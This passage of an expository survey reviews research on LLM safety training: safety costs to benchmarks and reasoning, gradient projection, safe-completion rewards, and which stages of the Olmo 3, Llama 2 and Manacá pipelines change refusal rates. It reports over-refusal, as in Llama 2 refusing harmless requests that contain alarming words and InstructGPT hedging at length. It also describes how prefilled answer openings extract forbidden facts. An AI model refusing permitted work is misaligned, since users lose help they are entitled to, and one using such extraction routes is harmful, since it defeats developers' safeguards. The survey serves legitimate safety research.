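where γ sets the weight of the added term. An update that earns reward by making the model worse at predicting ordinary text now loses something on that term. PPO-ptx reduced the losses on every test and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, and raters liked the answers as much as before. DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged behind GPT-3.

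A stronger KL penalty worked less well. It cut the reward significantly, and the DROP and SQuAD scores never fully recovered, even with GPT-3 as the reference model. One likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to training requests, and few of those requests resembled these two tests. Questions about a supplied text made up 2.6% of the customer requests that OpenAI sampled.

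Lower benchmark scores need not make a product less useful. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. However, Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT could hedge at length when answering simple questions. They suspected that this was because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain facts.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study of the tax, in which RLHF similarly worsened performance on translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy in that study was model merging, which averages the weights from before and after training, but a slight loss remained.

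### Refusing harmless requests

To test how safety data affected Llama 2, Meta trained six versions on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, plus a share of about 100,000 safety examples that ranged from none to all. Adding safety data raised the average safety score and removed most of the worst answers, while the average helpfulness score stayed level. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, so the test could miss faults that those models did not penalise.

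One such fault was over-refusal, which Meta measured separately. It rose with the amount of safety data, but even the version trained on all of it refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless requests that Meta had chosen because they looked harmful, such as one for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The model had partly learned to react to words like "bomb" rather than to what the user wanted.

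Some of Meta's safety training data made the model less useful. To produce safer examples, Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a request, recorded the answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This made the model refuse more harmless requests, and it could make answers vague on harmful requests that the model already handled well. Meta therefore used the technique only on harmful requests, and only when its safety reward model scored the new answer higher than the original.

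*SAGE* (Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues, 2025), a later audit, suggests that Llama 2 remained unusually cautious. In the audit, a language model played users with 32 different personalities who tried to get harmful material from seven models over several turns.

| Model | Conversations with a refusal | Conversations with harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B and 13B) | 49–59% | 2.4–3.7% |
| GPT-4o | 14–20% | 5.5–6.2% |
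| Mistral (7B and 8x7B) | 15–16% | 8.2–9.5% |

The ranges cover conversations with limits of five, six and seven turns. Jindal and colleagues calculated an index by multiplying the share of conversations without harmful content by the share without a refusal. GPT-4o scored 78% and the two Llama 2 models 44% and 49%. The index counts every refusal as a fault, even though most of the simulated users wanted something harmful. Mistral 7B scored almost as well as GPT-4o, although its model family produced harmful content more often. Some opening questions did deserve an answer. For example, when a user asks whether baking soda can shrink tumours, a plain "no" is safer than a refusal.

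Preference training on a mixture of ordinary and safety data can avoid most over-refusal on everyday requests. In tests by Janiak and colleagues, the instruction-tuned starting model wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless requests and accepted 17.4% of harmful ones. After DPO, it wrongly refused 1.4% and accepted 1.9%. The harmless requests were ordinary instructions, not the borderline kind that caused problems for Llama 2. For PPO, the researchers had to keep the KL divergence below 6 because false refusals rose steeply above that.

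### The safety tax on reasoning models

Safety training seemed to reduce usefulness much more in reasoning models. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-Instruct on worked reasoning. Huang's team fine-tuned it for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers, using one of two datasets. Each DirectRefusal answer has short, fixed reasoning followed by a refusal, while SafeChain answers have long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model. An automated judge determined the unsafe rate from the model's answers to 1,000 other harmful requests.

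| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model better at mathematics and science but far less safe. DirectRefusal almost eliminated unsafe answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than Qwen had been before any reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by seven points and removed only about half of the unsafe answers. The AIME results are noisy because the competition has just 30 problems, so SafeChain's ten-point loss there amounts to only three problems. DirectRefusal's loss on MATH-500, which has 500 problems, is much too large to be noise.

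The pattern varied on two other reasoning models built from Qwen-32B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and LIMO-32B. DirectRefusal lowered both models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only one point, perhaps because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data, but the unsafe rate fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. On LIMO-32B, SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by eight points and did not make the model safer.

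The experiment by Huang and colleagues is too narrow to support their conclusion that a trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. The training set contained no harmless requests and no mathematics, so nothing in it trained the model to keep reasoning. DirectRefusal also trained the model 5,000 times to think briefly and stop. A full pipeline mixes in other tasks, as Microsoft did in the last stage of MAI-Thinking-1 to stop its reasoning from deteriorating.

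The definition of "harmful" also matters. Huang and colleagues include a test question that asks for a Spanish swear word, and they count a correct answer as a violation. A language student would consider it over-refusal if the model declined to answer.

Later researchers changed the data and the training method. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off than longer reasoning, so the brevity of DirectRefusal may matter less than the uniformity of its examples. It also describes a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) starts with brief instruction tuning on reasoning about safety, then applies verifiable-reward RL to requests of moderate difficulty. Selecting by difficulty makes sense with GRPO, which provides no training signal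 when all the answers to a request earn the same reward.

### Safety updates that avoid general abilities

Mixing in general data works indirectly, since one set of examples has to repair what another set damages. Gradient projection tries to prevent the damage at each step. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, compute the safety gradient g and also the gradients for a few samples of general data. They convert the general gradients into perpendicular directions of length one, u₁, u₂ and so on, and subtract the part of g that lies along them:

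g′ = g − (g · u₁)u₁ − (g · u₂)u₂ − …

In a model with two weights, the safety gradient might be (3, 4) and the general gradient might point along the first weight, so u₁ = (1, 0). The projected gradient is then (0, 4), so training changes only the second weight, and a very small step leaves the general loss the same. Safety improves more slowly, because the step has length 4 instead of 5. The projection protects the general loss less reliably as the weights move, so Sun and colleagues recompute the general directions every five steps for DPO and every 30 for instruction tuning.

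Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained with instruction tuning and then DPO, using 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject and WildChat measure safety, IFEval tests instruction following, MMLU tests knowledge, and AdvGLUE tests language understanding on deliberately altered text. Higher scores are better for every measure in the table.

| Safety training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | AdvGLUE |
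|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 46.3 |
| Plain | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 34.5 |
| With 10,000 general examples | 75.7 | 17.6 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 44.7 |
| With merging | 83.3 | 36.0 | 62.1 | 70.2 | 43.7 |
| With projection | 94.5 | 45.8 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 43.7 |

Plain training lowered instruction following by 24 points, and projection reduced that loss to just under 10. But projection also scored about 5 points lower than plain training on StrongReject and 14 lower on WildChat. Merging kept more instruction following but less safety than projection, so the choice between them depends on which a developer needs more. Training only LoRA weights, which some researchers recommend for avoiding the loss of instruction following, left IFEval at 16.8 here. Projection worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, where it restored IFEval from 51.9 to 64.0, close to the original 64.3. StrongReject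 was slightly higher than after plain training, and WildChat was only two points lower.

Sun and colleagues summarise each run by averaging the percentage changes across ten benchmarks. On Llama, this average rises from 19.7% with plain training to 33.0% with projection, but it is misleading because one benchmark accounts for more than the whole 13.3-point rise. The original model scored only 1.90 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, so the difference between 0.28 after plain training and 3.28 with projection adds 15.8 points to the average. The researchers advise readers to look at the separate benchmarks.

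Projection also protects only the abilities that the general samples cover. In a DPO test on Qwen, a direction taken from helpfulness data did little to restore the SimpleQA score, while one taken from truthfulness data restored it but lowered the IFEval score. Using both directions gave the best balance.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the outputs of the network's layers. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. The researchers run 1,000 general examples through the model and collect the inputs to a layer in a matrix K. They then allow only weight changes Δ that satisfy ΔK = 0, which gives

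(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

The layer's output for those examples therefore does not change. Suppose a layer has the weights (2, 1) and general text always produces the input (1, 0). The output is 2, and it stays 2 if training raises the second weight to 5. A harmful request that produces the input (1, 1) now gives 7 instead of 3, so the model can respond to it differently. In a real model, inputs from general text extend at least a little in nearly every direction, so Niu and colleagues treat the directions where they hardly extend as free to change.

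They combined this constraint with GRPO, using a safety classifier as the reward and no KL penalty. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the attack success rate on HarmBench fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, and the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 41.9% to 19.5%. The MATH score barely changed, from 74.8 to 75.1, and the coding score stayed at 24.1. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the HarmBench rate fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, but the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction following, also fell, from 96.2% to 93.2%. DPO on safety preferences lowered the same Llama model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 34.2% to 14.8%, compared with 16.8% for the constrained model. However, DPO also lowered its school mathematics score from 75.4 to 62.6, while the constrained model scored 76.4.

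A comparison with ordinary GRPO matches OpenAI's experience with the KL penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the models safe but less able, and adding the penalty preserved their abilities but greatly reduced the safety gain. The null-space constraint did better than either. However, when Niu and colleagues raised the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, which leaves fewer free directions, general ability improved and safety declined.

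These are good results for ordinary chat models, but neither team tested the long-reasoning models on which Huang and colleagues found the largest losses. None of the 14 benchmarks that Niu and colleagues used measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, so they could have missed a rise in over-refusal.

### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI changed what its safety training treats as a good answer. The earlier training taught a model to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of how this could fail. When asked in neutral, technical language for the electrical values needed to set off a firework composition from a distance, OpenAI's o3 gave full details. When asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious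 wording, it refused outright.

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead of the request. In the instruction-tuning stage, a model reads the safety policy and chooses between a direct answer, a general answer without usable detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. OpenAI then trains on the resulting reasoning and answer without the policy text. In the reinforcement learning stage, one reward model scores helpfulness, h, and another scores safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

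r = h × s

These invented scores show how the formula would treat three answers to the firework request:

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values and instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Relevant safety standards and advice on licensed suppliers | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A reward for correct refusal would give the last two answers the same score. Multiplying the scores gives the useful one six times the reward and, like Microsoft's gate for MAI-Thinking-1, gives a clearly unsafe answer no credit for being helpful. Minor violations get a partial score, so training also encourages the model to make its remaining mistakes less serious.

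OpenAI trained two models with a set-up like that of o4-mini, one to refuse and the other to use safe completion. Both had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training. OpenAI tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and used a reasoning model to judge the answers. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about as safe otherwise. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other model's on harmless and unclear requests, and scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale on malicious ones.

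The large gain on malicious requests partly reflects the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a refusal with safety information 2. Human judgements are therefore valuable here. Between three and five reviewers, who had not seen OpenAI's policy, compared the models' answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 87% | 90% |
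| Share of comparisons in which the answer was more helpful | 30% | 53% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers rated a third fewer of the safe-completion model's answers as clearly unsafe than of the other model's. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, the two models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness. The judge found slightly more violations from the safe-completion model on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though OpenAI thinks these were less serious.

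OpenAI's released models showed larger differences. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% for o3, and found GPT-5's more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%. GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the controlled pair is better evidence of the training method's effect. Neither comparison includes a model without safety training or a test of mathematics or coding, so they don't measure how much safety training reduces reasoning ability.

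### Less varied answers

Preference training can also make a model's answers less varied. With a small β, RLHF can make answers with slightly lower scores very rare. That may not matter for arithmetic, but it can be a problem for someone who wants ten different story ideas.

Janiak and colleagues asked each of their models for 16 answers to every test request. They measured how diverse the answers were by averaging three scores, based on overlap in wording, similarity of meaning and whether one answer implies another. Their four preference methods were PPO, DPO, KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad) and ORPO (which combines a preference loss with instruction tuning).

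The averages were similar for all methods. When variety was measured by similarity in meaning, however, every preference method except ORPO produced less varied answers than instruction tuning alone. ORPO may have avoided this drop because its loss keeps training the model to imitate the example answers, but it was also the least safe of the four on unfamiliar harmful requests.

Users can get more variety by raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more likely to be chosen. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 made answers more diverse for every method without reducing factual accuracy or necessarily weakening safety, though the answers became less concise. Janiak and colleagues' conclusion that this largely offsets the loss seems too strong, because they found the reduced variety in meaning at 1.0, the highest temperature they tested. Their preference data also mixed ordinary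 and safety examples, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss came from safety training.

DPO and KTO often made answers longer than the instruction-tuned model's, while PPO tended to make them more concise. DPO's longer answers helped when a refusal needed to suggest alternatives, but gave ordinary users more to read than they needed.

### Which losses can better training avoid?

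A loss is avoidable if different training produces an equally safe model without it. Much of the unhelpfulness of hard refusals is avoidable in this sense, since the two models in OpenAI's controlled comparison were about equally safe and reviewers clearly preferred one for helpfulness. Most of Qwen's loss in instruction following was also avoidable, because projection restored the ability and left the model almost as safe.

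It is harder to tell whether the reasoning loss was avoidable. Huang and colleagues did not show that it was, because no version of s1.1-32B combined DirectRefusal's low unsafe rate with the original reasoning scores. But their dataset was very crude, and this probably explains much of the loss. Niu and colleagues made ordinary chat models much safer with little effect on mathematics. Some conflict between safety and general ability may remain even with good data, because protecting general ability more tightly reduced the safety gains in their tests.

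Some narrowing of a model's output is inherent in preference training, which can make some answers more likely only by making others less likely. Developers can limit this narrowing with a larger β, but the model then learns less from the preferences.

The policy inevitably withholds dangerous details from some people who have a legitimate need for them. A licensed firework technician who wants exact ignition values gets less from GPT-5 than from o3. An arsonist could type the same request, and a model with access only to the text has to treat both users alike. Better training can still enable the model to give the technician everything except those values.

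## Which training stage produces the safety gains?

Developers usually credit the pipeline as a whole. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its model of the same name, attributes the model's success to careful data curation, rigorous experiments, new methods and better infrastructure. Meta used three safety techniques, all of them on the Llama 2 model it released: instruction tuning on safe answers, RLHF with a safety reward model, and training the model to answer as though a safety instruction came before the request.

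Such accounts describe what a developer did without attributing the result to any part of it. Each stage introduces new data as well as a new loss. If a developer puts thousands of refusals into the instruction-tuning data and none into the preference pairs, the unsafe rate will probably fall during instruction tuning and stay the same or rise during DPO. That result would be little evidence of whether DPO can teach a model to refuse. To separate the effect of the data from that of the method, researchers need to measure safety after every stage and run experiments that change one thing at a time.

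For plain harmful requests, most of the safety improvement in small open models seems to come from safety examples in the instruction-tuning data, and later training stages often undo part of it.

### Twelve Olmo 3 checkpoints

The Allen Institute released the weights of Olmo 3 7B after each training stage, so outsiders can measure how its safety changes during training. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of these checkpoints with the same prompts and judge. The twelve were the base model, three stages of the Instruct version, three stages of the Think version (which reasons before it answers) and five RL-Zero models, which the institute trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

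| Checkpoint | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after instruction tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 5.3% | 8.9% |
| Instruct, after RL (released) | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after instruction tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 12.2% | 18.2% |
| Think, after RL (released) | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Instruction tuning lowered the Instruct model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench by 36.0 points, slightly more than the whole pipeline's 35.1 points. On AILuminate, the rate then doubled between instruction tuning and release. DPO raised the unsafe rate on both tests in both branches. Reinforcement learning then lowered it in three of the four cases, but the Instruct model's AILuminate rate rose by another point.

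The rise at DPO may come from Olmo 3's preference pairs, many of which treat a larger model's answer as better than a smaller one's. The larger model's answer is usually more capable but not necessarily safer. If the larger model helps with a questionable request and the smaller one declines, the pair trains Olmo 3 to help.

Some differences in the table are too small to interpret. The SORRY-Bench test used 436 prompts, so the gap between 3.0% and 3.9% is four answers. When Latif and colleagues reran the instruction-tuned checkpoint with the same settings, they got 3.9% instead of 3.0% on SORRY-Bench and 5.4% instead of 4.8% on AILuminate. The released Instruct model is therefore about as safe on SORRY-Bench as it was after instruction tuning. On AILuminate, it gave about 60 more unsafe answers out of 1,200 than the instruction-tuned checkpoint, a difference much less likely to be noise.

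Fulfilment rates were higher under SORRY-Bench's own judge, but the pattern was similar. The base model fulfilled 55.4% of the requests, the instruction-tuned Instruct model 14.2%, the DPO model 24.9% and the released model 24.1%.

### Why the two branches are hard to compare

The Instruct and Think branches are not independent, because the institute started the Instruct version's instruction tuning from the instruction-tuned Think model (*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, 2026). The 3.0% therefore follows two rounds of instruction tuning, the first of which lowered the rate from 39.0% to 8.9%. The institute's technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), lists different instruction-tuning datasets for the two models, Dolci Think for the Think model and Dolci Instruct for the Instruct model.

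Reasoning at the time of answering, as well as reasoning training, may contribute to the Think model's higher unsafe rates. Qwen3 models can answer with thinking switched on or off, using the same weights. Latif and colleagues found that switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes they tested, by 1.7 to 9.1 points, although the smallest increase could be chance. The released Think model's rate was 3.7 points above the Instruct model's on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 points above it on AILuminate, so an effect of the size seen in Qwen3 could account for much of the gap.

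The test conditions also varied between models. Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text to continue and the later models their usual chat format. They let the Instruct models write up to 1,024 tokens and the Think models up to 12,000, which leaves a Think model more room to produce something unsafe. Each model answered each prompt once.

### Reinforcement learning without instruction tuning

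The five RL-Zero models started from the same base model and skipped instruction tuning. They differ in the tasks that earned rewards.

| Tasks used for reinforcement learning | Unsafe rate, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe rate, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 10.3% | 13.9% |
| A mixture | 20.2% | 25.8% |
| Code | 25.7% | 32.8% |
| Mathematics | 35.1% | 39.2% |
| General requests | 55.7% | 59.3% |

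The model trained on general requests became less safe than the base model, presumably because it had learned to answer whatever a user asked. It fulfilled 89.0% of the harmful requests, according to SORRY-Bench's judge. The model trained on precise instructions was about as safe as the instruction-tuned Think model. However, a low unsafe rate doesn't necessarily mean that the model refused, because an answer can also be too poor to help anyone.

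Models that started from the same weights and were all trained by reinforcement learning differed by 45 points, which is a strong reason to doubt that the type of training alone determines safety. The rewards and prompts must matter a great deal.

### Llama 2 and the case for safety RLHF

Meta's experience with Llama 2 seems to contradict the Olmo results. Its team began with instruction tuning on safe answers and found that the model learned from them quickly, often writing more detailed safe answers than the average annotator. After a few thousand examples, the team switched entirely to RLHF for safety. Annotators wrote requests designed to provoke unsafe answers and chose the safest of several replies. Meta then trained a safety reward model on their choices.

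Meta then combined its two reward models. It used the safety score as the reward for answers to requests the team had tagged as risky and for any answer with a safety score below 0.15, and used the helpfulness score in all other cases. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold flagged 55% of the unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe.

Meta compared two intermediate versions of the model, only one of which was trained on these adversarial requests during RLHF. That version had higher safety scores, with far fewer answers scoring near zero, and its helpfulness scores stayed about the same. Meta also gives the example of a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early instruction-tuned version wrote a plausible message from a robbed traveller, while a late RLHF version refused.

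The scores came from the safety reward model, and the training was designed to raise them, so they probably overstate the improvement. More importantly, both versions in the comparison had RLHF, so the experiment measures what safety data adds to RLHF. It does not test whether the same effort spent on more instruction tuning would have worked as well. The scam email is even weaker evidence, because several rounds of training separate the two versions.

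Where the developers put their safety data explains most of the contradiction with Olmo 3. Meta put a lot of it into the preference stage, and safety improved there. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tülu 3's recipe adds safety data at instruction tuning, through three public datasets, WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. It also reports that the reinforcement learning stages of OLMo 2 1B, which follows the same recipe, contain no new safety data.

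### Instruction tuning with and without safety examples

If the data matters this much, instruction tuning without safety examples should do little for safety. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 base models on about 10,000 examples each and varied the share of safety examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the answers and reasoning in the examples. The table gives the average attack success rate on seven tests that mix plain harmful requests with disguised ones.

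| Model | Before instruction tuning | No safety examples | Half safety examples | Only safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.4% | 37.3% | 17.2% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.1% | 29.1% | 22.8% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4% | 20.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% |

Safety examples account for all of the smallest model's improvement, since general examples alone made it less safe. They account for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the largest model's improvement. The 4B model improved much less, and training it on safety examples alone worked worse than training it on an even mixture of safety and general examples.

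The pattern weakened when each model learned from reasoning it had written itself. In this setting, general examples alone lowered the 8B model's rate to 11.6%, slightly below the 12.6% it reached when half the examples were about safety. However, Zhao and colleagues had the model reason about the possible consequences of an answer even for harmless requests, so the general examples may have taught some caution without mentioning anything dangerous.

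*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) gives a cleaner example of instruction tuning without safety training. It describes a model with 1.7 billion parameters that Brazil's National Laboratory for Scientific Computing built for Portuguese. After instruction tuning on 291,223 examples, the model refused only about 1% to 3% of harmful requests.

### How ordinary preference training erodes refusals

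A model that has learned to refuse can stop doing so after a later training stage unrelated to safety. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a partly pretrained, one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 and pretrained it further on web text. They then instruction-tuned it on 100,000 examples that included refusals, and ran DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" near the beginning. A separate classifier gave the same result for 97% to 99% of answers.

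DPO reduced the refusal rate by an average of 32.2 points across three sets of harmful requests. The rate fell by 11.7 points on AdvBench, which consists of blunt harmful requests, and by 51.9 points on the unsafe half of XSTest. These averages come from three runs with different random seeds, so they are better evidence than the single Olmo 3 run that DPO can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

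Reinforcement learning had a similar side effect. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach the instruction-tuned model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 59%, but its refusal rate fell by 16.9 points. The training included no harmful requests and no rewards for refusing or complying, so the updates that improved the arithmetic evidently also made the model refuse less.

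DPO on data that includes pairs chosen for safety usually has the opposite effect, as in the tests by Janiak and colleagues and by Niu and colleagues. Latif and colleagues also cite STAIR, a method that combines instruction tuning on reasoning about safety with repeated rounds of DPO. STAIR raised the StrongReject score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 0.41 to 0.88 (higher is safer), but it is unclear from that result how much of the gain came from DPO and how much from instruction tuning.

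### Three failed attempts with DPO

Training on safety pairs does not always work. Menezes and colleagues report three failed attempts to make Manacá refuse harmful requests using DPO, two on the model's first generation and one on its second.

The first attempt to make Manacá safer used preference pairs from the harmful part of an existing dataset, none of them written by the model, and it failed. The second used on-policy data, pairing a good refusal with the harmful answer Manacá had given, which in theory is the best kind of pair for this purpose. A cautious run of 24 steps had no effect. After a longer run of 153 steps, the model ranked the training pairs almost perfectly but refused none of 16 new harmful requests. The last attempt used about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers from another project, along with a second public dataset, and again produced no useful change.

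The figures from the longer run show how this can happen. With β = 0.1, the chosen refusals had an average DPO reward of +0.85, so their log-probability had risen by 8.5, making each refusal as a whole about 4,900 times as likely. But if a refusal has 40 tokens and the gain is spread evenly over them, each token becomes only about 24% more likely, and an opening word that had a 1% chance rises to about 1.2%. The model still opens with an offer to help and continues from there. The DPO loss doesn't measure this, because it compares existing complete answers rather than the ones the model writes for a user.

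Menezes and colleagues then returned to instruction tuning. They trained LoRA weights on 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests, and 1,700 general examples. The resulting model refused 97.2% of 218 new harmful requests, according to their automatic check. They read the other six answers and found that only one gave real harmful help. The model wrongly refused 9.2% of 184 harmless requests.

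The share of general data also affected over-refusal. An earlier version with the same refusal examples but only 200 general examples refused half of the harmless requests in a small test. The researchers later ran the training six times, changing only the share of general data. As that share rose from 10% to 50%, over-refusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9%. Refusals of harmful requests fell from all 16 to 14 of 16, but the test is too small to establish much loss of safety.

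These results don't allow a fair comparison between DPO and instruction tuning, because two of the DPO attempts used an older model and none paired the same 1,539 refusals with harmful answers. DPO might have worked with a longer run or a higher learning rate. Still, the second attempt failed even though its training metrics looked good, so anyone using DPO for safety should also check what the model writes.

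### Does the data or the algorithm decide?

In these experiments, the data mostly determines whether safety improves or declines. Instruction tuning on one set of examples produced a model that refused almost nothing, while tuning on another produced a model that refused almost all harmful requests. DPO weakened refusals when trained on general preference pairs and strengthened them when trained on many safety pairs. GRPO weakened them when the reward was for arithmetic, but Niu and colleagues made models safer with GRPO by using a safety classifier as the reward.

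The algorithm still affects how well a given dataset works. When Ivison and colleagues trained on Chatbot Arena votes, DPO lowered safety much more than PPO did. DPO also weakened refusals when Razin and colleagues trained on preference pairs, most of which contained two refusals. Instruction tuning on the preferred refusals would have raised their probability directly.

The starting model may explain why DPO worked for Janiak and colleagues but not for the Manacá team. Janiak and colleagues began with a model that already refused more than four-fifths of harmful requests, while the Manacá team's model refused almost none. DPO and RLHF both adjust probabilities relative to a reference model, so an answer that the reference almost never gives needs a very large increase in probability before it appears. Reinforcement learning also can only reward refusals that the model produces. If a model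 refuses 2% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers to each request, 85% of those groups of eight will contain no refusal.

Instruction tuning avoids both problems because the developer supplies the refusal. This suggests that instruction tuning introduces refusals and preference training then improves when and how the model uses them. Meta followed roughly this order. Nobody in these studies has tested the idea directly by running the same safety DPO on models that start with different refusal rates.

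### Safety data in pretraining

All of this evidence concerns training after pretraining. A rival explanation is that post-training only covers up what a model learned earlier, and that lasting safety depends on the pretraining data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested this with SafeLM, a family of models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5, then had a model rewrite moderately harmful passages as educational material. The worst passages became conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and lessons about why the behaviour is wrong. They also inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text.

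Before any post-training, prompts that invited the model to complete a harmful text succeeded 44% of the time with an ordinary base model and 11% of the time with the safety-pretrained one. After instruction tuning with safety examples, the success rate was close to zero for both, so ordinary pretraining followed by this tuning was enough for plain harmful requests.

The models differed again after a further fine-tune on GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems:

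| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tune |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal conversations added | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons added | 20.0% |

Adding the warning tag during pretraining brought the rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when Maini and colleagues introduced it only during instruction tuning. The effect of the safety data therefore lasted through the training on mathematics much better when the data was added during pretraining.

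Removing harmful text from the pretraining data without replacing it made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had never seen unsafe material and so had not learned how to respond to it. Adding refusals and explanations produced the biggest improvements. Safety instruction tuning also uses refusals, so part of the gain from safety pretraining may come from using the same kind of data earlier and in much larger amounts.

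Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Safe Data* that even perfectly clean data would not be enough. They built an artificial world of drugs and health effects, in which a user may ask what a drug does but not which drug would cause a given injury. They removed every forbidden statement from a small model's pretraining data. After instruction tuning, the model refused direct requests. But when the researchers supplied the first word or tag of its answer, it gave the forbidden information 30.6% of the time, and after a harmless fine-tune it did so 43.2% of the time. The model had learned that a given drug causes heart failure, for example, and could work backwards from the injury to the drug.

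Removing all mention of harmful effects nearly eliminated these failures, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%. Li and colleagues got a better result by inserting short safety judgements throughout the pretraining text, so that the model learned to assess what it had just written. This reduced the two failure rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, and accuracy was 75.0%.

They tried the same method on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on real web text. This model resisted attacks better than both SafeLM and a model with ordinary pretraining. All three models refused nearly every direct harmful request after instruction tuning, as Maini and colleagues had found.

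### Safety training between pretraining and post-training

Zhao and colleagues added a safety mid-training stage to the Qwen3 base models. They started with 185,000 prompts, a quarter of them unsafe. For each prompt, the base model wrote a structured note on the user's goal, the relevant facts and the likely consequences, then a chain of reasoning and an answer. Another model checked the results. Training on about 200 million tokens of this material lowered the average attack success rate from 30.4% to 8.4% for the 1.7B model, from 34.1% to 6.6% for the 4B model and from 25.4% to 4.9% for the 8B model.

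Mid-training also made safety last longer. After instruction tuning on general examples alone, the mid-trained 4B model had an attack success rate of 7.6%, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary model trained on its own reasoning and 29.1% for the ordinary model trained on Claude's. In GRPO runs, replacing a mixture of safety and general tasks with general tasks alone lowered the ordinary 4B model's safety by 13.2 points and the mid-trained model's by 1.4.

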